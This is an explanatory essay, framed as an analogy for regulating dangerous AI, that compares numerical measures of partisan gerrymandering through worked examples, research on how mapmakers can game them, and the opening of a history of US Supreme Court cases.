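# Choosing among conflicting measures: gerrymandering tests and thresholds for dangerous AI

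## How gerrymandering is measured, and why the measures can conflict

Gerrymandering means drawing electoral district boundaries to give one party or group an advantage. The word dates from 1812 in Massachusetts, and several lawsuits over the practice have reached the US Supreme Court. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen numerical measures of gerrymandering, and courts, legislatures and redistricting commissions have had to decide whether any should have legal force.

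Public bodies often have to put a number on a quality whose meaning people dispute. Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to build or release. They can count the arithmetic operations used to train it, test what it can do, or estimate the chance that it causes harm, but these measures can conflict. The gerrymandering dispute is older, has an extensive legal record, and depends on arithmetic that anyone can do by hand.

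### Contested properties and three separate choices

Electoral fairness is a contested property, meaning that people disagree about what it is, so nobody can check a measure of it against an agreed truth. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) starts from a simpler dispute, over whether a painter used oils or tempera. Both sides agree on what counts as an oil painting, so a closer look at the canvas could settle the matter. Gallie was interested in disputes where nobody can assume that kind of agreement.

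In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) contrast fairness with height. Ruler readings vary, but if the ruler has no systematic error, the average of many readings approaches the person's true height. Fairness has no such true value until somebody has said which understanding of fairness they mean. Jacobs and Wallach were writing about computer systems that score people, for instance on their risk of reoffending. They argue that the seemingly technical disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness in that field are really about values. They want people to debate those values openly, because conducting the disputes in mathematics shuts out the people whom the systems affect most. *The Measurement Revolution*, a 2026 paper on measurement in economics, makes the related point that a researcher choosing between candidate measures may be choosing between concepts, and not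 only between ways of measuring one concept.

*A Comparison of Partisan-Gerrymandering Measures* (Warrington, 2018) tests fourteen measures on a dozen invented elections. To judge which measures erred, Warrington first had to label some of the elections fair and others unfair, and conceded that "there is no gold standard" for these labels.

Anyone who uses a number in this setting has to choose a measure, a baseline, and a threshold. The measure is the rule that turns observations into a score. The baseline is what one compares the score with, such as zero, past elections, or a set of neutral alternatives. The threshold is the score at which a legal or practical consequence follows. A threshold may be a trigger, which only starts a closer examination, or a presumption, which settles the matter unless the other side proves otherwise.

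Lawmakers can set a threshold without choosing a measure. *Bounds and Bugs* (DeFord and Veomett, 2024) quotes a bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2021. Under the bill, a congressional map would unduly favor a party if modeling showed a likely bias of more than one seat in states with 20 or fewer districts, or more than two seats in larger states. The bill listed the efficiency gap, the declination, partisan asymmetry and the mean-median difference as acceptable ways to measure that bias, and added that there might be others, but did not choose among them.

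### Packing, cracking and two maps

Most American legislators represent single-member districts. A state divides its territory into districts of nearly equal population, and each district elects the one candidate with the most votes. Votes for a losing candidate, or beyond what the winner needed, don't help a party win seats. The number of seats a party wins therefore depends on where the district lines are drawn as well as on how many people support it.

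Tapp (2018), in *Measuring Political Gerrymandering*, imagines 50 voters, 30 of them red and 20 blue, in five districts of ten. If every district has six red voters and four blue ones, red wins all five seats. A mapmaker working for blue could instead put nine red voters in each of two districts and four in each of the other three. Red would then win only two of the five seats with 60% of the vote. The mapmaker has packed some red voters into districts that red wins by much more than it needs, and has cracked the rest, spreading them too thinly to win. Nearly everyone who studies gerrymandering agrees that it works this way, but Campisi, Ratliff and colleagues (2018) point out in *Declination as a Metric to Detect Partisan Gerrymandering* that neither "packing" nor "cracking" has a broadly accepted definition.

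A slightly smaller example, with 400 voters in four districts of 100, is enough to show how the main measures work. There are 244 Republicans and 156 Democrats, so Republicans have 61% of the vote. The Republican shares in the four districts are 58, 60, 62 and 64% on map 1, and 40, 66, 68 and 70% on map 2. Republicans win all four seats on map 1 and three on map 2, where Democrats win the district that holds 60 of their 156 voters. From here on, a positive score means an advantage for Republicans.

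### The efficiency gap: equal waste

The political scientist Eric McGhee devised the efficiency gap, and *Partisan Gerrymandering and the Efficiency Gap* (Stephanopoulos and McGhee 2015) proposed a legal test based on it. Under this measure, an ideal map makes both parties waste the same number of votes. A party wastes every vote it receives in a district it loses, and every vote beyond half of the total in a district it wins.

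Efficiency gap = (Democratic wasted votes − Republican wasted votes) ÷ all votes cast

| District | Map 1, R–D | R wasted | D wasted | Map 2, R–D | R wasted | D wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58–42 | 8 | 42 | 40–60 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 60–40 | 10 | 40 | 66–34 | 16 | 34 |
| 3 | 62–38 | 12 | 38 | 68–32 | 18 | 32 |
| 4 | 64–36 | 14 | 36 | 70–30 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 244–156 | 44 | 156 | 244–156 | 94 | 106 |

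On map 1 the gap is (156 − 44) ÷ 400, or 28%. On map 2 it is (106 − 94) ÷ 400, or 3%.

There is a shortcut, which also exposes what the measure rewards. A party's waste in a district equals its votes there, minus half the district's votes if it won. Summed over the state, a party wastes all of its votes minus half a district's worth for each seat it holds. Subtract one party's total from the other's, divide by all votes, and the details of the districts drop out. With equal turnout everywhere, what remains is:

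Efficiency gap = (seat share − 50%) − 2 × (vote share − 50%)

For map 1 this gives 50 − 22 = 28, and for map 2 it gives 25 − 22 = 3. A zero gap would require 72% of the seats for 61% of the votes. With four districts, the closest possible share is three seats, or 75%, so map 2 has the best possible efficiency gap in this state. Map 1 has the largest possible pro-Republican gap.

The factor of two has drawn most of the criticism. Duchin (2018), in *Gerrymandering metrics*, notes that a party with 65% of the votes and 65% of the seats is scored as the victim of a gerrymander, with a gap of 15% against it. Tapp shows that a party with more than 75% of the vote scores as disadvantaged even if it wins every seat. Stephanopoulos and McGhee regard the factor as a virtue because single-member districts usually give the leading party a bonus in seats, and the factor finally provides a principled figure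 for how large that bonus should be.

But the size of the gap, and even which party it favors, can depend on how one counts surplus votes. Warrington describes two variants. The first counts only losing votes as wasted, and the second counts a winner's surplus from the loser's total instead of from the halfway mark, which doubles it. On map 2 the original gap is +3%. With losing votes only, Republicans waste 40 and Democrats 96, and the gap becomes +14%. With the doubled surplus, Republicans waste 148 and Democrats 116, and the gap becomes −8%, an advantage for Democrats.

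Stephanopoulos and McGhee also proposed thresholds: 8% for the lower houses of state legislatures and two seats for congressional maps. Each would work as a presumption, and only for maps whose gap was unlikely to vanish during the decade of their use. A state could still defend its map by showing that legitimate policies or its political geography had caused the gap. As a state house plan, map 1 would be far over the line. As a congressional plan it would be under it, since 28% of four seats is 1.12 seats. (They computed congressional gaps only for states with at least eight seats, so a four-seat state lies outside the range they had in mind.)

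### Partisan bias and the mean-median difference: symmetry

An older ideal is partisan symmetry, which holds that both parties should win the same share of seats for the same share of votes. If Republicans would win 65% of the seats with 60% of the vote, then Democrats should also win 65% of the seats with 60% of the vote. Seats need not be proportional to votes, so the winner can receive a large bonus, provided the other party would have received the same bonus with the same vote share.

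An actual election shows only one side of that comparison, so analysts have to construct the other. They usually do this with uniform swing, adding or subtracting the same number of percentage points in every district until the statewide vote reaches the chosen level. The partisan bias measure applies this method to a hypothetical tied election.

Partisan bias = seat share in a tied election − 50%

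Republicans have 61% of the vote, so simulating a tie means subtracting 11 points from their share in every district. On Map 1, their shares become 47%, 49%, 51% and 53%, so they win two of the four seats and the bias is zero. On Map 2, their shares become 29%, 55%, 57% and 59%, so they still win three seats and the bias is 75 − 50 = 25 points.

The mean-median difference is based on the same ideal but is measured in votes instead of seats. Under uniform swing, it is how far short of half the vote a party can fall and still win half the seats.

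Mean-median difference = median district vote share − mean district vote share

On map 1 the median is 61, halfway between 60 and 62. The mean is also 61, so the difference is zero. On map 2 the median is 67 and the mean is 61, a difference of 6 points. We can check the interpretation by subtracting 17 points from the Republican vote share in every district on map 2. The shares become 23%, 49%, 51% and 53%, and Republicans win half the seats with 44% of the vote.

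So the map on which Democrats win nothing is perfectly symmetric. *Implementing partisan symmetry* (DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues, 2019) proves that a map is fully symmetric exactly when its district vote shares are spread symmetrically around their mean, and evenly spaced shares always are. Map 2 has the largest partisan bias possible with four districts, because at most three of them can be above the average.

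DeFord and colleagues show that with four districts, the mean-median difference equals the mean minus the midpoint between the highest and lowest shares. For map 2 that is 61 − 55 = 6. If a map gives Democrats a seat, its lowest Republican share is below 50%, so the score must be positive unless its most Republican district exceeds 72%. In this state, almost any ordinary map that lets Democrats win a seat will therefore score as biased toward Republicans. DeFord and colleagues call such results paradoxes and name one after Utah, where the choice of a test later ended up in court.

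A defender of symmetry can argue that the score is not wrong in these cases, because Democrats would win only one seat of four with half the votes on map 2, and that is unequal treatment. This argument works only if a tied election is worth considering. Stephanopoulos and McGhee doubt that it is in lopsided states, and they argue that people who call a map a gerrymander mean that it helps a party in actual elections. They also doubt uniform swing. In contested districts in the 2006 House elections, the average swing was 4.2 points toward Democrats, but individual districts ranged from 19.2 points away from Democrats to 34.6 points toward them.

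In their own ten-district example, the two ideals conflict. Party A wins 70% of the vote in three districts, 54% in five and 35% in two, which gives it 55% overall and eight seats. The efficiency gap is 30 − 10 = 20% in A's favor. If A loses five points in every district, the overall vote is tied and the five districts at 54% fall to 49%. A then keeps only three seats, so partisan bias is 20 points against it.

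### The declination: margins in line with seats

Warrington's own measure, the declination, is based on the traces that packing and cracking leave in the parties' winning margins. To calculate it, analysts order the districts from least to most Democratic, space them evenly from left to right, and plot the Democratic vote share in each. They then mark the center of the group of districts Democrats lost, the center of the group they won, and the point on the 50% line where the losses end and the wins begin. The declination is zero if these three points lie on a straight line. Otherwise it is the angle of the bend, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

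Declination = (θ_D − θ_R) ÷ 90°

Here tan θ_D is twice the average amount by which the Democrats' vote share exceeds 50% in the districts they win, divided by their share of the seats. θ_R is defined the same way for Republicans.

On map 2, Democrats win one district, a quarter of the seats, by 10 points over half. That gives a slope of 2 × 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.80, or an angle of 38.7°. Republicans win three districts by 16, 18 and 20 points over half, an average of 18, which gives a slope of 2 × 0.18 ÷ 0.75 = 0.48, or an angle of 25.6°. The difference is 13.0°, and dividing it by 90° gives a declination of about 0.14. On map 1, Democrats win no districts, so there is no second group to average and the declination is undefined. This limits the measure's use in small states, where one party often wins every seat.

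This measure treats a map as fair, with a score of zero, when the ratio of the parties' average surpluses equals the ratio of their seats. On map 2, Democrats hold a third as many seats as Republicans, so a score of zero would require their average surplus to be a third of the Republicans' 18 points, or 6. It is 10, which counts as mild packing of Democrats. The simpler lopsided-means measure takes the same two averages and subtracts one from the other, giving 10 − 18 = −8 points. By this measure, Republicans are the packed party and the map favors Democrats.

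The declination can also vary widely while the efficiency gap stays at zero, and vice versa. Campisi and colleagues construct seven elections in eight districts where the winner always has exactly 75% of the vote. Both parties waste the same number of votes in every district, so the efficiency gap is zero whether a party wins one seat or seven, while the declination ranges from −0.51 to 0.51. They also construct seven elections with closer races, in which the declination stays at zero while the efficiency gap ranges from about 25% in favor of one party to about 25% in favor of the other.

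| Measure | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Republican seats | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Seat share minus vote share | 39 points | 14 points |
| Efficiency gap | 28% | 3% |
| Mean-median difference | 0 | 6 points |
| Partisan bias | 0 | 25 points |
| Declination | undefined | 0.14 |
| Lopsided means | undefined | −8 points |

Under the 2021 House bill, an official who chose the efficiency gap would find map 1 over the limit, at 1.12 seats, and map 2 under it, at 0.12. An official who chose partisan bias would find no bias on map 1 and a bias of exactly one seat on map 2, which is the limit.

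The results look different again when each measure is compared with its historical variation instead of with zero. Warrington calculated how much each measure varied across 1,166 American elections since 1972. By that standard, the efficiency gap on map 1 is extreme, at about four standard deviations. On map 2, the partisan bias is nearly three standard deviations and the mean-median difference is one and a half, but the declination is well under one and would not stand out. The comparison is rough because those elections all had at least seven seats, while these maps have four, and with four seats partisan bias can only change in steps of 25 points.

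### Shapes, and neutral maps as a baseline

All of these measures use only a list of vote shares, so two maps with identical lists get identical scores wherever the voters live. The oldest way to account for geography is to score the shapes of the districts. The Polsby-Popper score divides a district's area by the area of a circle with the same perimeter (4π × area ÷ perimeter²), and the Reock score divides it by the area of the smallest circle that encloses the district. A circle scores 1 on both. A square scores about 0.79 on the first and 0.64 on the second, and a long, tentacled district scores near zero. These compactness scores can reveal contorted district lines, but modern mapmakers can gerrymander without drawing them. DeFord and Veomett cite research showing that a map with respectable shape scores can still be an extreme partisan gerrymander.

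The newer approach compares a map with an ensemble, thousands of computer-drawn maps that follow the legal criteria and ignore party. Duchin, a mathematician, explains how to build one. The analyst divides the state into small units, such as precincts or census tracts, and treats two units as linked if they touch. A map sorts these units into connected groups, which are the districts. The districts must have nearly equal populations and reasonably compact shapes, and meet any other state requirements, such as keeping counties whole. Starting from one valid map, the program moves a unit from one district to its neighbor, checks the rules, and repeats this thousands or even trillions of times, collecting maps along the way. Another common method merges two neighboring districts at each step and splits the merged area in a new way, which changes the map faster.

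The analyst applies the votes from a past election to every map in the ensemble and counts the seats each party wins. Duchin reports such a study of the 99-seat Wisconsin State Assembly. With the 2012 votes, Republicans won between 49 and 61 seats across the ensemble's 19,184 maps, most often 55. They won 60 under the legislature's map, a result more extreme than 99.5% of the alternatives. Such an outlier suggests that something besides the stated criteria guided the mapmaker.

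The ensemble baseline avoids a problem with the other measures, which can make a map look gerrymandered when nobody has manipulated it. Duchin imagines a state where every household contains three Republicans and two Democrats. However one draws the lines, each district is 60% Republican, so Republicans win every seat and the efficiency gap is at least 30%. Every map in an ensemble would give this same result, so any one of them would be typical.

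Which of the two example maps is an outlier depends on where voters live and what rules mapmakers must follow. If the 156 Democrats live evenly across the state, neutral maps will mostly look like map 1. Map 2 would then be the outlier, because someone must have searched for a way to draw a 60% Democratic district. If many of the Democrats live in a single city about the size of one district, and the law tells mapmakers to keep cities whole, neutral maps will look like map 2. Map 1 would then be the outlier, because it splits the city. The vote shares and every score in the table are the same in both cases.

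Ensembles also require choices. Analysts have to translate vague legal rules into code, decide what to compare, and decide how unusual a map must be to count as a gerrymander. In *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric* (2024), Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett show that a mapmaker can game each of four common measures when it is used alone. They prefer to compare seat counts, because an outlying number of seats has an obvious meaning, unlike an outlying mean-median difference. *Computational Redistricting of Iowa's Congressional Districts* (2025) reports that Iowa's enacted map did worse than the simulated maps on vote share but was not an outlier, and still interprets this as suggesting bias in the redistricting process. A reader with a stricter standard of evidence could conclude from the same finding that bias had not been shown.

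Using an ensemble as the baseline also involves a value judgment, because it means accepting whatever results follow from the rules and from where people live. Duchin admits that it seems unreasonable for 60% of the votes to earn all of the seats, even where geography makes it unavoidable. Someone who believes that a large minority deserves some representation will still object after learning that the result was typical.

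### Why better data cannot remove the conflict

Some disagreements between experts in these cases come from imperfect data. The experts have to choose which past elections to use, guess how people would have voted in districts where one party ran no candidate, allow for uneven turnout, and run the map-drawing program long enough to get a fair sample. Better records and software can reduce these disagreements.

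The example has none of these problems. Its 400 votes are known exactly, turnout is equal and every race has two parties, yet map 2 gets the best score possible for this state on the efficiency gap and the worst possible on partisan bias. Better forecasts of how voters swing would make the partisan bias figure more trustworthy, but it still would not measure which party wasted more votes. The efficiency gap is based on equal waste, partisan bias and the mean-median difference on symmetry, and an ensemble on resemblance to neutral maps. Duchin writes that each approach has "a different normative principle at its core", so anyone who adopts one also adopts its principle.

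Ramsay (2025), in *'Partisan Bias' is Like 'Cancer'*, takes a similar view of the vote-based measures and sorts them by the wrong each is meant to detect: a party winning more seats than its vote share warrants, voters counting for less in some districts than in others, or the two parties facing different terms. This sorting is open to argument, since Ramsay puts the mean-median difference in the second group, with the declination, while DeFord and colleagues treat the mean-median difference as a measure of symmetry.

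People who agree on an ideal can still disagree about how to measure it. In a sample of 4.62 million computer-drawn maps, Ramsay found that measures within one group sometimes disagreed even about which party a map favored, as the declination and lopsided means do on map 2. These disagreements are narrower, and a shared aim at least gives people grounds for preferring one formula to another. But perfect information about the votes would not settle them either, because they concern how to weigh a party's margins against its seats, or whether a surplus vote is as wasted as a losing one. A legislature or court that adopts a formula takes a position on such questions, even if unintentionally.

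## What the measures say about real maps, and how they can be gamed

A made-up state with four districts proves that the measures can conflict, but not how often they conflict on maps that legislatures have drawn, or whether a mapmaker who knows the formula can get around it. To study both questions, researchers have scored more than a thousand past elections and written software that searches for lopsided maps whose scores look fair.

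### Invented elections with the answers marked in advance

Warrington labeled the twelve invented elections in advance, so we can count each measure's mistakes. The scores here come from the first version of the comparison, *A Comparison of Gerrymandering Metrics* (2018), which covers twelve measures instead of fourteen.

In eight of the twelve elections, Warrington saw no clear partisan gerrymander. Three of these give seats in steady proportion to votes, in a fourth Democrats sweep ten districts with 64% of the vote, two have many close races, and two have hardly any. Three other elections ought to set off an alarm. In one, Democrats win most of the seats with 44% of the vote. In another, the state is tied and Republicans have packed and cracked the Democrats. The third is a reverse gerrymander, where Democrats have only 30% of the vote but take a good share of the seats by winning narrowly.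 (The twelfth election is a mild case.)

The scores below are in standard deviations, based on how much each measure has varied in past elections. Positive scores again mean a Republican advantage.

| Invented election | Warrington's view | Efficiency gap | Partisan bias | Mean-median | Declination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep with 64% | fair | −2.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | undefined |
| Many close races | fair | −2.14 | 2.16 | 0.23 | −0.56 |
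| Hardly any close races | roughly fair | −0.72 | −1.08 | −4.41 | −0.99 |
| Most seats with 44% | gerrymander | −2.86 | −1.08 | −2.11 | −2.03 |
| Textbook packing and cracking | gerrymander | 2.67 | 2.16 | 1.38 | 2.18 |
| Reverse gerrymander | gerrymander | −2.67 | 2.16 | 1.38 | −1.95 |

Suppose we call a map a gerrymander when its score is at least two standard deviations from zero. The efficiency gap then catches all three gerrymanders but gives three false alarms, on the sweep and on both elections with many close races. Partisan bias gives false alarms on the same two close-race elections, though it points to the opposite party from the efficiency gap, and it misses the majority won with 44%. The mean-median difference gives false alarms on both elections with few close races and misses the textbook gerrymander. Both symmetry measures point to the wrong party on the reverse gerrymander.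 The declination gives no false alarms and narrowly misses one gerrymander.

Warrington ranks the declination first, but he invented it and also decided which elections the measures should flag. His labels for the three elections that should raise an alarm are hard to dispute. His "fair" labels are more debatable. Someone who thinks 64% of the vote should never earn every seat would say the efficiency gap correctly flagged the sweep. The ranking also depends on the threshold. Lopsided means, a measure about which Warrington has "serious reservations", makes no mistakes at two standard deviations. At one and a half, it wrongly flags all three proportional elections, while the declination no longer makes any mistakes.

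### Real elections on which the measures conflict

Warrington also scored 1,179 elections held since 1972 for the US House and the lower houses of state legislatures. In some of them, the gerrymander was fairly clear without a measure. In North Carolina, Democrats won 7 of 13 House seats in 2010 with 45% of the vote. In 2012, on a new map drawn by one party, they won 4 of 13 with 51%, and a politician involved in the process has admitted on the record that the map was a partisan gerrymander.

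In Washington State's 1992 House election, Democrats won all but one of the seats with less than 60% of the vote, and many of their wins were narrow. The result was an extreme Democratic advantage by the efficiency gap but an extreme Republican one by partisan bias, which is calculated by shifting the vote to a tie and so turns all the narrow Democratic wins into losses. Warrington finds it hard to see how anyone could call the plan pro-Republican, and would accept calling it a moderate Democratic advantage. Partisan bias and a variant of the declination also show advantages for opposite parties in the 1974 Missouri and 1990 Alabama elections, both of which looked reasonably fair to Warrington.

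The largest efficiency gap in four decades occurred in the 2010 House election in Massachusetts, where Democrats won every seat. DeFord and Veomett cite research showing that the state's political geography makes it virtually impossible to draw a congressional district with a Republican majority, so the gap may not be the result of gerrymandering.

The measures still conflict in evenly divided states. Warrington lists the ten most extreme elections by each measure among the 647 in which both parties had between 45% and 55% of the vote. The efficiency gap and partisan bias share five of their ten. The mean-median difference shares none of its ten with either of them, although partisan bias is also a symmetry measure.

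### Whether the choice matters in close states

Stephanopoulos and McGhee (2018), in *The Measure of a Metric*, were much less concerned about which measure to use. Summarizing the article on the Election Law Blog, Stephanopoulos wrote that in many electoral settings "any measure will do". They compared three measures of state house plans from 1972 to 2014, using only elections closer than 55 to 45. Partisan bias had a correlation of 0.89 with the efficiency gap and 0.91 with the mean-median difference, and the correlation between the latter two was 0.80. A factor analysis, which looks for a hidden quantity behind several observed ones, found a single factor that accounted for 97% of the variance.

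Across all of Warrington's elections, close or not, the efficiency gap correlates at only 0.61 with partisan bias and 0.50 with the mean-median difference. In another post on the Election Law Blog, Stephanopoulos praised Warrington's paper and read it as confirming that all the common measures are reliable in competitive states, and that partisan bias and the mean-median difference should not be used elsewhere.

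That reading is too generous, given the lists of extreme cases, but both sets of numbers can be right. The formulas explain much of it. Take a party whose statewide vote share V is a little over half. In a simulated tie, the party loses each district where it had between 50% and V. McGhee calls this range the counterfactual window. Subtracting one formula from the other, with equal turnout, leaves:

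Efficiency gap − partisan bias = share of districts in the window − 2 × (V − 50%)

In a tied state, both terms on the right are zero and the measures are identical. If V is 52%, the second term is only 4 points, and the difference between the measures depends largely on how many districts fall in a window two points wide. Each such district adds 1 point to the difference in a state house with 100 seats, but 11 points in a congressional delegation of nine. Stephanopoulos and McGhee based their correlations on state houses, whereas every election on Warrington's three lists for close states was congressional.

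A correlation also describes the elections as a group and guarantees little about any one of them. At 0.80, one measure accounts for 64% of the variance in the other. That is good enough for a political scientist estimating the average effect of gerrymandering over decades, and *Simulated packing and cracking* (Buzas and Warrington, 2020) mentions one such study in which four measures led to the same general conclusion. It is less useful to a court, which has to judge a single map, and parties seldom go to court over obvious cases.

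### More seats for the same votes

McGhee proposed a way to choose between measures without labeling elections first. His efficiency principle says that a measure must show a greater advantage for a party if that party wins more seats with the same votes. Stephanopoulos argued on the Election Law Blog that this is what many people mean by gerrymandering. *The Measure of a Metric* made the principle the first of its four criteria. The other three are that a measure should be distinct from other electoral values, apply to a broad range of elections, and fit electoral history.

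The two example maps from the previous section show that symmetry measures violate the principle. Moving from map 2 to map 1 gives Republicans four seats instead of three with the same 61% of the vote. The efficiency gap rises, as it should, but partisan bias and the mean-median difference both fall to zero. A supporter of symmetry can accept this, since Democrats would also have swept the state with 61%. But anyone who accepts the principle has to reject both measures, at least in states like this one.

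The efficiency gap passes only because every district in the example casts 100 votes. Real districts differ in how many residents can vote and how many do. Veomett (2018), in *The Efficiency Gap, Voter Turnout, and the Efficiency Principle*, splits the principle into two parts. The first is the one above, and the second is that a party's measured advantage must shrink if it wins more votes but no more seats. The efficiency gap fails both parts when turnout varies.

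The reason is visible in the shortcut formula. If one counts wasted votes in districts of unequal turnout, the seat share drops out and something else takes its place:

Efficiency gap = (share of all votes cast in districts the party wins − 50%) − 2 × (vote share − 50%)

Suppose that five districts cast 120, 120, 60, 50 and 50 votes, and each party gets 200 of the 400. If Republicans win only the two large districts, their districts cast 60% of all votes, and the efficiency gap is 10% in their favor. If they win only the three small districts, their districts cast 40% of all votes, and the gap is 10% against them. They win one more seat with the same number of votes, but the gap moves 20 points against them. Veomett also constructs elections with an efficiency gap of zero and a very large disproportion between seats and votes.

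Stephanopoulos and McGhee responded on the Election Law Blog that they had simulated thousands of plans in which the major parties' vote shares ranged from 25% to 75%, a third party took up to 20%, and turnout differed between districts by up to a factor of 15. They offered the results as evidence that the efficiency gap satisfies the principle. This can show that violations are uncommon in the plans simulated, but a counterexample still refutes a general rule. McGhee partly concedes the point in his own paper on the subject, whose abstract appeared on the same blog. He writes that only a modified version of the efficiency gap works under a wide range of conditions. One possible repair is to define the gap by the equal-turnout formula even where turnout is unequal. More seats for the same votes then always raise the score, but the measure no longer counts wasted votes.

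In a 2017 SCOTUSblog essay, "The efficiency gap is a measure, not a test", McGhee warned that using one measure to capture several concepts makes it worse at measuring any of them. To learn whether an advantage will last, for instance, analysts should shift the election results by plausible amounts, check whether the gap remains, and treat that as a separate measurement.

### Simulated packing and cracking

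A measure might violate the efficiency principle only in cases that never arise. To find out whether violations occur in practice, Buzas and Warrington slightly gerrymandered real election results. Their program picks the district that a party won most narrowly and moves enough of that party's voters out to give the other party a 55 to 45 win. It then spreads those voters over districts the party is already losing (cracking) or already holds (packing). The statewide vote stays the same and one seat changes hands, so the score should move toward the party that gained the seat.

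In one example, Democratic vote shares in ten districts range from 37% to 75%, and the closest Democratic win is at 60%. The program cracks that district by lowering its Democratic share to 45% and moving the other 15 points to the three safest Republican districts. This raises the Democratic share in each of those to 45%, and Republicans still win them comfortably.

| Share of simulations in which the score moved the right way | US House | State houses |
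|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gap | 100% | 100% |
| Declination | 99.9% | 100% |
| Partisan bias | 53% | 34% |
| Mean-median difference | 46% | 31% |

These results come from 1,900 simulations on House elections and about 2,600 on state house elections. The efficiency gap's perfect score is expected, because it follows from the formula when turnout is equal. The symmetry measures' low scores are more informative. Buzas and Warrington illustrate one failure with the 1996 House election in Louisiana, where Republicans won five of seven seats. Cracking a Democratic district gives them a sixth. But the displaced Democrats push two Republican districts above the statewide Democratic average, and those districts would go Democratic in a tied election. Partisan bias therefore shifts from 21 points in the Republicans' favor to 7 points against them.

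The gap between the measures narrows when elections are less predictable. Buzas and Warrington repeated the exercise after adding random errors, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, to each district's vote. In House elections, the efficiency gap and the declination still moved the right way 89% and 87% of the time. In state houses, which have many close districts, they did so only 63% and 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the mean-median difference and 46% for partisan bias.

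The exercise ignores geography, so some of the simulated changes might be impossible to draw. It also assumes that gerrymandering means winning more seats with the same share of the vote, which is nearly the efficiency principle. Buzas and Warrington were responding to political scientists whose requirements for a measure started from symmetry, and who had found that only partisan bias met them. They agree that it is useful to know what would happen in a tied election. But they advise against using either symmetry measure to compare a map with an ensemble, because that method works only if worse gerrymanders get more extreme scores.

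### Searching for maps that pass

All of these tests use elections or vote shares that nobody had arranged to produce a good score, but people will arrange them once the score matters. DeFord and Veomett note that two consultants to a Wisconsin court in 2024 called zero partisan bias "preferable", and that a popular public map-drawing app describes smaller values of partisan bias as better. Both descriptions encourage mapmakers to aim for a partisan bias near zero.

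Ratliff and colleagues tested how much a party could win while keeping a measure within an acceptable range. They examined the efficiency gap, the declination, the mean-median difference and the GEO metric, which counts how many more districts a party could make competitive if neighboring districts swapped some voters. For the efficiency gap, they used the 8% threshold that Stephanopoulos and McGhee had once proposed, and they applied the same threshold to the mean-median difference. They used 16% for the declination and for a ratio based on the GEO metric, because those scales are twice as wide.

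Their program starts from one map and makes ten random changes in a row, throwing out any map whose score falls outside the acceptable range. It then starts again from whichever of the resulting maps gives the chosen party the most seats. They ran it for both parties on the congressional map and both legislative maps of six states, using the votes from one statewide race in each state. The table gives the smallest and largest number of Republican seats the searches found for five of the eighteen maps.

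| Map (seats) | No limit on scores | Declination in range | Efficiency gap in range | GEO ratio in range | Mean-median in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, Congress (13) | 3–12 | 5–8 | 5–8 | 5–10 | 3–12 |
| Pennsylvania, Congress (18) | 7–15 | 8–11 | 9–11 | 9–12 | 8–15 |
| Texas, Congress (36) | 20–34 | 23–31 | 23–30 | 23–31 | 20–34 |
| Texas House (150) | 92–124 | 92–109 | 93–123 | 91–113 | 92–124 |
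| Pennsylvania House (203) | 105–145 | 105–120 | 105–123 | 105–130 | 105–145 |

With the same votes, a Texas mapmaker could give Republicans anywhere from 23 to 30 seats in Congress and stay within the proposed limit on the efficiency gap. These numbers are approximate, because the program let district populations differ by somewhat more than the law normally allows and the searches were not exhaustive. That is why one Texas House search with a limit reached a result one seat more extreme than the search without one.

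Ratliff and colleagues conclude that all four measures can be gamed. That is correct by their definition, which requires only that a party reach its maximum number of seats on some map with the score still in range. But the table also shows that three of the measures constrain mapmakers a good deal in most places. In the Pennsylvania House, a limit on the efficiency gap lowers the Republicans' maximum by 22 seats, though none of the four limits lowers the Democrats' maximum. Using several measures together doesn't prevent gaming either. For both chambers in Pennsylvania, the researchers found maps that gave Democrats their maximum while all four scores were acceptable.

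A regulator could respond by narrowing the range. This would rule out some extreme maps, except under the mean-median difference. But because of where voters live, almost every map in a neutral ensemble for the Pennsylvania House has scores that favor Republicans, so a narrow range around zero would exclude most of the maps that a fair-minded person might draw there. Separate limits for each party or state would look like favoritism. Setting them would also require an ensemble, and the main attraction of the simple formula was that anyone could calculate it without one.

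When an ensemble isn't feasible, Ratliff and colleagues recommend the GEO metric, which they helped invent. Warrington had likewise ranked his own measure, the declination, first, and McGhee had proposed a principle that favored measures based on wasted votes. This isn't improper, because people build measures to capture what they already think gerrymandering is, then test them against the same idea. But it means a court can't simply defer to whichever measure won the most recent comparison.

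The mean-median difference did worst in the gaming study. Limiting it lowered a party's maximum number of seats only on Pennsylvania's congressional map. In Texas, every congressional map the program found while maximizing Democratic seats was within the range, and maps with a score of about −0.003 gave Democrats anywhere from 8 to 16 seats. A defender of symmetry could answer that the study measures extremity by counting seats, so a measure that ignores seats was bound to fail. DeFord and Veomett, whose 2025 version of the study extends the criticism to partisan bias, conclude only that nobody should use either measure alone or as a proxy for whether a map produces an extreme number of seats.

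Ratliff and colleagues would drop the mean-median difference altogether. For their second piece of evidence, they compared each enacted map with a neutral ensemble of 20,000 maps. Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional map, which the state's supreme court had rejected as a gerrymander, was an outlier on the other three measures and the seat count, but not on the mean-median difference. The mean-median difference instead flagged the Pennsylvania House, the Michigan House and the Texas Senate, three maps that nobody had accused of being gerrymandered. Seetharaman (2021), in *A Comparison of Metrics For The Identification of Partisan Gerrymandering*, ran a similar test of seven measures on ten elections, and only partisan bias and the mean-median difference gave wrong answers. That adds little, because the sample is tiny and the statistical test treats even small departures from an ensemble's average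 as significant. The Pennsylvania case is stronger evidence because a court ruled against the map, so the verdict didn't depend on the researchers' own definition of a gerrymander.

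## Why US federal courts refused every numerical test, 1986 to 2019

Federal judges distrusted numerical tests long before researchers showed how mapmakers could game them. Between 1986 and 2019, the US Supreme Court decided five leading cases on partisan gerrymandering. It never struck down a map on that ground, and in the fifth case it barred federal courts from hearing such claims.

### Bandemer: a claim without a standard

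The first of these cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Davis v. Bandemer* (1986), concerned Indiana, where Republicans had drawn the legislative maps in 1981. At the next election, Democrats won 51.9% of the vote for the state House but only 43% of the seats. They argued that the maps violated the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which requires states to treat people equally under the law.

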